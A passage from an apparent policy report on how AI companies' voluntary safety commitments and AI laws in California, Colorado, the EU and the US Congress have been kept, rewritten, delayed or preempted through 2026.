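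New guidance wouldn't stop private lawsuits. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this reduced the value of paid subscriptions. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely largely on the executives' public replies to Amodei's essay. They must show that the companies made an agreement, which is harder than showing that four executives liked the same idea. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own for safety, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

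For advocates, this means a company's lawyers will find it easier to approve a promise to the public or a government than one negotiated with a competitor. Even such a promise probably carries some risk if it depends on what competitors do, because a plaintiff could call it an invitation to collude.

### The sequel and the six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei turned to legislation, for which Anthropic had already set out a framework in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wanted the law to require risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, to limit how fast AI can improve itself, and to hold back models that become dangerously capable before safeguards catch up.

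Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as people intend). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that he promised to extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

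A company can also try out a rule that it wants imposed on everyone. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research on making future models more capable, though safety work may continue. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The gap is about what we would expect from the example, since a company can accept a much longer wait if its rivals have to wait too.

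Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, which he had invited to study Anthropic's internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks of a year, the other 46 weeks would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. Smaller research projects also continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

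Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied within hours. UA.News reports that they proposed flexible limits on how far AI systems could surpass human intelligence, which is different from delaying a training run. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Anthropic, says Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October. If so, Hassabis's public support in September had not visibly slowed Google's releases.

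Acting alone did not obviously hurt Anthropic. Its shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the essay. Investors at least didn't treat the delay as a serious loss of business.

### Too weak, or a shield for incumbents

Critics who want more caution doubt that anyone can hold Anthropic to these steps. Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the share-sale prospectus it filed on 26 October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. But it is much harder to verify than a published report, and rivals could not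 safely rely on it in a conditional pledge.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds even the proposed law weak. He says evaluators have not received full employee-like access because companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also thinks a company could easily game a required risk report, and notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate policy for itself. He wants Amodei to say whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Amodei has called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His answer would show how much of his objection depends on competitors.

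Other critics think the plan protects the companies proposing it. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls it a classic case of raising rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a burden and then asks the state to impose it on everyone else. Townhall's columnist argues that large companies can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit but startups cannot. He suspects that Amodei left product liability out of the September essay because it would cost Anthropic more. But in November Amodei wrote that regulation should not weaken existing liability, and that complying with a new law should not protect a company from being sued.

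The choice of evaluators gives these critics another argument. The American Conservative points to financial and family ties between METR's funders and Anthropic's leadership, although METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to serve as an evaluator. Even if Accenture is honest, a rival has little reason to trust an inspector that Anthropic chose and pays. Having a public agency appoint the inspectors, or at least license them, would answer part of this objection. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, would still object that nobody is checking the regulator.

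Suppose one company in the two-company example is a small startup, and the safeguard costs it 30 instead of 10 because an audit costs about the same whatever the company's size. If both companies have to adopt the safeguard, the large one still gets 6, but the small one gets 8 + 8 − 30 = −14. The small one may close, and the large one would then take its customers. A rule that raises safety can therefore also reduce competition, even if the people who wrote it were sincere.

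SB 53's revenue threshold avoids most of this harm by exempting small companies from the full duties. The exemption does little damage to safety as long as exempt companies are too small or too far behind to take much business from the others. DeepSeek's success makes that harder to assume. Lowering the threshold would cover more companies like DeepSeek, along with startups that pose little danger and can't afford the audits.

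## How company promises are broken or withdrawn

Laws with revenue thresholds exempt small companies from some duties, but a company of any size can drop a voluntary commitment. Since 2023, AI developers have dropped commitments, worded them too vaguely for anyone to tell whether they were kept, and failed to act on clear ones. They have also interpreted their commitments narrowly, rewritten them, and made them depend on what rivals do.

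### Scoring the White House commitments

In one sentence of the 2023 White House commitments, companies promise to empower trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, advance privacy and protect children. To check whether companies had kept their word, Wang and colleagues had to decide what protecting children meant. They gave Meta credit for working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Encryption also advances privacy, so both Meta and critics of its encryption could cite that sentence in their favour.

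The researchers took their 30 yes-or-no indicators word for word from the commitments and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company earned a point only if its own publications through the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses didn't count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, or 76 percent. They blamed many of the disagreements on ambiguous wording, and the whole team settled those cases by discussion.

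OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83 percent, compared with an average of 53 percent. Anthropic followed with 80 percent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent, but it had signed only in July 2024 and had less time to publish anything. Every company reported what its models could do, which it would have wanted to advertise anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

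Companies did worst at protecting their models' weights, or parameters, from theft. The study's abstract gives an average score of 17 percent, with 11 companies scoring zero, but its results section gives 23 percent. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which gets zero in the lower average and full marks in the higher one. Either way, most companies published nothing to show they had kept this promise.

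Some high scores are misleading. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either and got most of their marks automatically. The eight that did averaged 84 percent.

The study's main limitation is that it scores what companies disclose rather than what they do. Seven of the eight commitments did not require a company to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. High scores can mislead too, because the researchers gave credit for any step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did something that contradicted it.

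We also can't tell from the scores whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored higher because their existing practices fit the commitments better.

### The Seoul deadline

The promise companies made at Seoul was much easier to check, because their safety frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Ten months after that deadline, METR still listed six signatories without a framework. None of the six faced a penalty for breaking the promise.

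The Seoul text committed companies to publish a framework, and also not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has faced that decision, but they can check whether its framework still contains the promise. Since February 2026, Anthropic's framework has contained it only with conditions.

### Narrow readings and small rewrites

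The White House commitments included a promise to share information about risks with other companies and governments. Meta claimed it had kept this promise by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues disagreed because they counted only information that was not public. Google similarly called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental when the model's safety report was late.

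OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex by saying that the model could not work independently for long periods. A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against misalignment for any model with high hacking ability that the company uses internally on a large scale. The requirement doesn't mention independence, but the neighbouring column, which explains the risk, does mention the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's reading is possible, although the wording of the requirement better supports its critics' reading.

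A company can also change a promise before it has to keep it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels and requires a stricter level when a model reaches certain capabilities. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for the next level by the time it developed models at the current one. According to the policy's change log, it dropped that promise in March 2025, saying that dangerous capabilities do not develop in neat levels.

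On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, which it activated for the first time later that month. The old standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered, while the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger at this level came mostly from large numbers of people tricking a model into helping them. That may be right, but when a company relaxes a standard shortly before it first applies, outsiders cannot tell whether the analysis or the deadline prompted the change.

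### OpenAI ties its safeguards to its rivals

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold, and even during development if a model reaches the more severe Critical threshold. OpenAI counts only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, a much higher bar than SB 53's.

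The change that drew the most criticism, announced in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned in the framework that its safeguards can do less to prevent a severe harm if a rival has already made that harm more likely.

OpenAI set conditions for relaxing its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker ones. It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done so, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also remain more protective than the rival and share information to prove it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards stand at 10 on some scale and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 3. OpenAI could then drop to 4, so the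 least careful developer would determine how far OpenAI's safeguards could fall. The condition about overall risk ought to limit the drop, but several companies could each decide that their own reduction was too small to matter.

Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, judges whether the safeguards on a new model are sufficient. Under the framework, it must consider the baseline risk from other companies' models every time. The four conditions, including the public announcement, don't apply to these routine judgements.

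The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can act without the group, though the board can reverse the decision.

The rewrite also removed persuasion from the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI no longer required tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and would only consider them. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse. It also gave safety drills a lower priority, preferring continuous testing of its safeguards.

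Critics found the remaining commitments loose. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) examined what the framework requires and what it only requests. It concluded that the framework does not require any risk evaluations, or require the board's safety committee to hold the chief executive to account for skipping one. The study also objected that the framework prioritizes evaluating only three of 24 categories of AI risk, but this criticism is weaker because OpenAI chose to concentrate on the most severe harms.

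A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, approved of the direction of the safeguards against misuse but said it was unclear what level of assurance would be enough. That would also make it hard for a campaigner to prove a breach.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

PC Gamer quoted Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, as saying that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's safeguards fell behind its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that every version of the policy until 2026 kept the promise to pause. In October 2024, Anthropic said that a rewrite of the policy maintained its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it withdrew that commitment sixteen months later.

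Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help expert teams create new biological weapons far deadlier than past pandemics, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their weights to roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones to more kinds of use. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

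Anthropic's remaining commitment to pause depends on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match them. Neither promise applies if one close rival is careless, so Anthropic has promised no delay in the race that most people in the industry describe, with several companies months apart and at least one cutting corners.

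Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and a longer laboratory trial was inconclusive. Second, politics had moved away from regulation. Third, some of the safeguards that later levels would need were too hard for one company. RAND had said that its highest security level was currently impossible and would probably require help from the national security community.

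Anthropic also argues in its policy document that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. In a statement to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

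These reasons are plausible, and Anthropic was open about them. It pointed out that it could have kept the promise in name only by making the later levels easy to meet. But the policy had worked while it was fairly easy to follow. Anthropic says it built better filters for dangerous biological requests to comply with ASL-3, and that doing so was a reasonable burden. It withdrew the pledge before reaching the levels where keeping it would have been much harder, which is when the public would have needed it.

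Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely regard this as a broken commitment. One could answer that Anthropic always called the policy a living document, and that withdrawing a promise in public differs from secretly violating it. For a campaigner the difference is small, because in both cases the promise would not have held when it was needed.

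### OpenAI's rule on critical models

OpenAI made a similar promise in its 2025 framework. If a model reaches the Critical threshold for hacking, the company will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached that threshold. It said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

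On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* noted that the threshold had been theoretical until then. OpenAI said the extra security would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

The voluntary rule appears to have constrained OpenAI, although its effect is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face attack a few weeks earlier. It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed the rule, which calls for a halt, since the company only slowed down. The framework allows development to continue once OpenAI has specified what a Critical standard requires. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI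 was still rewriting it on 18 August, when its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds. OpenAI was therefore deciding what the rule required while applying it.

### What makes a promise harder to drop

Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Precise wording makes a promise harder to reinterpret, but it can make the company more likely to rewrite it. Anthropic's first policy specified how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities during testing (1 percent) and required tests at least every three months. In October 2024 the company replaced the computing power rule with a general one and extended the testing interval to six months. It said that specific methods go out of date, and that the three-month schedule made teams test often rather than thoroughly.

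Precise promises probably last best when they don't depend on the science, such as promises about who may read a report or whether a former employee may criticise the company. For example, Anthropic's promise not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people raising safety concerns will not become outdated with the next model.

Setting a date for a promise makes it clear when a company has broken it. If the Seoul text had promised frameworks "in due course", nobody could have said that six signatories had failed to publish theirs. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy commits it to report on its models' risks every three to six months, so a missed report would be easy to notice. The policy also sets goals for improving safeguards, but Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments.

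Outside verification depends on who chooses the reviewer and what the reviewer examines. Under version 3.0, an outside reviewer of a risk report may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. The reviewer sees a nearly complete version of the report and may publish criticism, but not confidential information. These are good terms, but Anthropic chooses the reviewer. It has to arrange a review only if the report omits important information and covers a model that Anthropic itself judges able to speed up AI research dramatically. In February it said its current models did not yet require a review.

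Anthropic will commission an outside check, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its procedures. Such a check can catch a company that ignores its own policy, but it can't stop the company from changing the policy, because the auditor can only check compliance with the version in force.

A contract can stop a company from changing its promises alone, because it gives someone else the right to object. None of the frameworks described here is a contract. The closest is OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general over its restructuring, which OpenAI cannot rewrite alone. Campaigners could ask large customers to include safeguards in their purchase contracts, such as a requirement that the developer notify them within a fixed time if it weakens its framework. But a customer can waive its rights in exchange for a discount, and a bank buying a coding tool may not care much about biological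 weapons.

Publicity also makes a promise harder to change, provided someone notices the change. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect and to log the differences. It offers marked-up copies of versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, issued between April and the end of May 2026. It lists none for version 3.0, which rewrote the whole document, so readers had to compare the texts themselves.

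A watchdog that scores companies regularly can check for everyone whether they keep their promises. Wang and colleagues cite an index that has scored telecommunications and technology companies on users' rights since 2015. Kogen studied its 2018 edition, using internal documents and interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that it gave social movements clear, newsworthy information. This shows that the index helped campaigners, but not that companies kept their promises. A watchdog for AI frameworks could do more if companies published proposed changes a month or two in advance, when objections might still affect the decision.

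### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

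Outsiders can check some parts of the accord, such as whether a company has an auditor and a board committee, but they would struggle to say whether its internal controls are good. The committee promise is easy for OpenAI to keep, because its board already had a safety and security committee in April 2025. Outsiders can check whether a company is on schedule only if it announces when its auditor will start and when the findings will come out.

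The auditor is the strongest part of the accord, if the findings are public and the companies don't control what the auditor may examine. Even then, an audit of internal controls normally checks whether a company follows its own rules, so Anthropic could have passed one both just before and just after it withdrew its pledge to pause.

The accord is not a contract, so no outsider can hold a signatory to it. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". An overseer could at least publicise which companies had fallen behind. But the overseer would answer to Trump, who vowed on the day of the signing never to "stifle" AI, and the companies would not have to give the overseer any records.

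Mother Jones doubted that self-regulation would work, citing the financial collapse of 2007 and 2008. It quoted Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who had said in July that the risks would remain unless interventions changed the companies' incentives. By October, Anthropic, which had signed the accord, was also promoting a draft federal bill that would let the government block a model's release. The bill would apply only to a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The power is narrow, but a company could not remove it by revising its own policy.

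## How laws are weakened, delayed or overridden

A company can't revise a law the way it revises its own policy, but it can try to get one changed by suing, lobbying legislators and governors, and spending money on elections. Governments also undo AI rules for their own reasons. Since 2023 they have cancelled some, rewritten others before they took effect, and postponed others.

### Executive orders

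President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make this reporting routine, but it had not finished the rule when Donald Trump returned to office. Trump rescinded the order on his first day, 20 January 2025, without needing a vote or hearing.

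The government's AI testing body survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but still no statute establishes it. A June 2026 House draft bill would do so and give the center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Until Congress passes such a law, the center depends on whoever is president.

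Trump's successor could cancel his orders on the first day in office too. Days before that draft appeared, Trump signed one that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

### Colorado's law, replaced before it began

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law. Although the law dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophic risk, its history shows how quickly a state can undo a statute. It required companies to guard against bias in AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. Governor Jared Polis complained about its "complex compliance regime" when he signed it, and soon set up a working group to propose changes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).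 The legislature then moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) notes.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case that month. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between races or sexes, and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity.

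Colorado's attorney general and xAI jointly asked a judge to suspend enforcement of the law, and the judge agreed on 27 April. The order also covered any law that replaced the original that session. It barred the attorney general from pursuing any violation up to 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues.

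On 1 May legislators introduced SB 26-189 to replace the 2024 law. The Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 on 7 May and the House by 57 to 6 on 9 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, so the 2024 law will never take effect, as Morrison Foerster (2026) pointed out.

The new law drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days, and let them correct false data or ask for a human review where that is commercially reasonable. These duties start on 1 January 2027 unless the court intervenes. Until 2030 the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul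 of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that legislators also left out the diversity exemption that the Justice Department had challenged.

The xAI lawsuit probably affected the pace of the changes more than their content, apart from the diversity exemption. Polis had asked for changes for two years, and Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) mentions draft language that he released in March, before xAI sued. Even the sponsor of the 2024 law, Robert Rodriguez, called it "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

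The delays also made the law easier to replace, because nobody had come to rely on it. No company had spent a year complying with it, and no rejected job applicant had used it. By contrast, SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and developers have already published the documents it requires.

### What happens when a state defends its law

xAI has done worse in states that resisted. On 5 March 2026 a federal court refused to block a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The judge said xAI relied too much on generalisations about the industry to show that it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). SB 53 also consists mostly of duties to publish, so this is the nearest thing to a test of it so far.

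In September a judge again refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images of people (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed, then sued days before it was due to take effect. The judge thought that a company facing serious harm would have sued sooner.

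Neither refusal ends the lawsuit, and xAI could still win at trial, but the companies must obey the law in the meantime. xAI got a pause only in Colorado, where the state's lawyer had agreed to it.

### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

The European Union has delayed part of the AI Act. The act's heaviest duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, mainly because the technical standards for companies were not ready. The package of amendments that includes the delay, known as the digital omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

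The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028, a year's delay. The first of these duties will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the act. The omnibus law that made these delays also added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, so reopening a law doesn't always weaken it.

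The delay left frontier developers' duties largely unchanged because those had already applied for almost a year, and it is harder to argue that companies need more time to prepare for rules they are already following. But the missing standards were a real problem, since a company can't reasonably prove that it meets a requirement nobody has finished defining. A legislature that sets a starting date before the technical work is done makes this kind of delay more likely.

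### Federal preemption

In the United States, federal law can also override state laws on the same matter, which is called federal preemption. Congress can pass a statute barring states from regulating something, and courts can strike down a state law that conflicts with a federal one. The president can't override a state law simply by ordering it, and a federal agency can do so only with authority from Congress.

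In 2025 Republican leaders tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, with no federal safety rules to replace them. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. California's legislature passed SB 53 about ten weeks later.

Trump then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State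 AI* (2026).

The order required the Commerce Department to list the onerous state laws by 11 March 2026. The department had still not published a list when the law firm Jenner & Block wrote *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). Without the list, a state can't easily tell whether a new law will cost it money. That uncertainty may discourage legislators more than a short, definite list would.

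The administration also used direct pressure. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, had proposed a law much like SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and it had cleared a committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that the bill was "unfixable", and the bill failed in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force. Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the June primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, and he plans to bring the bill back.

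The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain how state laws conflict with its own rules. On 1 July 2026, almost four months late, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement. It argued that a state might push a company to alter accurate AI outputs for ideological reasons, and that the company deceives its customers if it does so without telling them. In the FTC's view, a state law that does this would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with the federal scheme. The FTC's example was Colorado's law, which the state had already replaced, but Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* explains that the FTC also objects to the new version.

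Few outside the administration accept this theory. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the commission that it can't preempt state laws Congress has not displaced. EFF (2026) also called the proposal a violation of free speech. Noah Kenney, a consultant on AI governance, told News From The States that its real effect was "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption". Even if a court accepted the theory, it wouldn't obviously apply to SB 53, because that law doesn't tell developers what their models should answer.

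### The FRONTIER Act and the move to a floor

Congress could override state AI laws, which the president and the FTC probably can't do. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have set federal duties for frontier developers and barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. At the 2025 pace of about eight leading models a year, the ban would have covered about 24 models.

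Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its broad preemption would make it do more harm than good. Twelve days after the draft appeared, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, warning that technology companies would use it in court against other state laws.

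Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. The clause appears to cover existing laws too, since the summary names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets. States would keep their general laws, protections for minors, and rules for businesses that use AI.

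In return, the federal duties would be stricter than California's in several ways. Large developers would need an annual independent audit. Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued, while SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which no official can do under SB 53. State attorneys general who opted in could also collect the fines, so enforcement would not depend entirely on the federal government.

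A new official in the Commerce Department could use regulation to raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, and the summary mentions no power to lower them. A future administration could therefore exempt some developers from the law without another vote in Congress. Under the original clause, states could not have responded with their own audit or reporting rules.

The industry wants a single rulebook, arguing that state rules are multiplying and sometimes contradict each other. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though that figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take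 Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the group's president, Matt Schruers, argued on 1 December that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most.

That argument is stronger for AI rules in general than for frontier safety. The FRONTIER Act's summary lists only three state statutes in this area, and California's and New York's differ mainly in how soon a frontier developer must report an incident. Small businesses are exempt from most of the duties.

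The November midterm elections changed the bargaining over the bill. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers strongly influenced their vote. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that replaces the bill's preemption clause with floor preemption, which overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

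A federal floor is easy to apply when laws differ on one point. Suppose a federal law gave developers seven days to report an incident. New York's 72-hour deadline would stand, and the federal deadline would replace California's 15-day one. A floor is harder to apply when a state law is stricter in one respect and looser in another, for example a shorter deadline with a smaller fine. Someone then has to decide which law protects the public more. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it isn't clear whether a court or an agency would decide.

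The table shows where each attempt stood in early December 2026.

| Attempt | Status | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | Senate removed it in July 2025 | None |
| Executive Order 14365 | In force | Overrides nothing; directs lawsuits and threatens broadband money |
| FTC policy statement | Proposed | None unless a court accepts its theory |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft; the FRONTIER Act followed | None |
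| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 and sent to committee, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows | None unless enacted; would displace state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act with a floor | Outline only | None unless enacted; would displace weaker state laws |

The bill expires when the old Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will still need four Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. A floor also gives the industry less reason to support the bill, since companies would take on federal duties and still have to meet the stricter state ones. On the December panel, Butler did not expect a comprehensive law within a year and Fiefia was not confident of one. If they are right, SB 53 and the RAISE Act will stay in force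 by default.

### Enforcement so far

A law that isn't weakened, delayed or overridden can still change little if nobody enforces it. California's attorney general has been able to seek fines under SB 53 since January 2026. By early December, there was no public record of a fine or court order, and his office would not say whether it was looking into the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI. Incident reports to the state are confidential, and its first anonymised summary is not due until 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell whether developers are filing any.

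The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. By early December it had announced no fine against a frontier developer and no order restricting a model. It can demand documents privately, so the lack of announced requests is weak evidence that it has made none. In 2025 the Commission also promised that, in the first year, it would assume good faith and work with companies that had signed its code of practice but not yet carried out every commitment.

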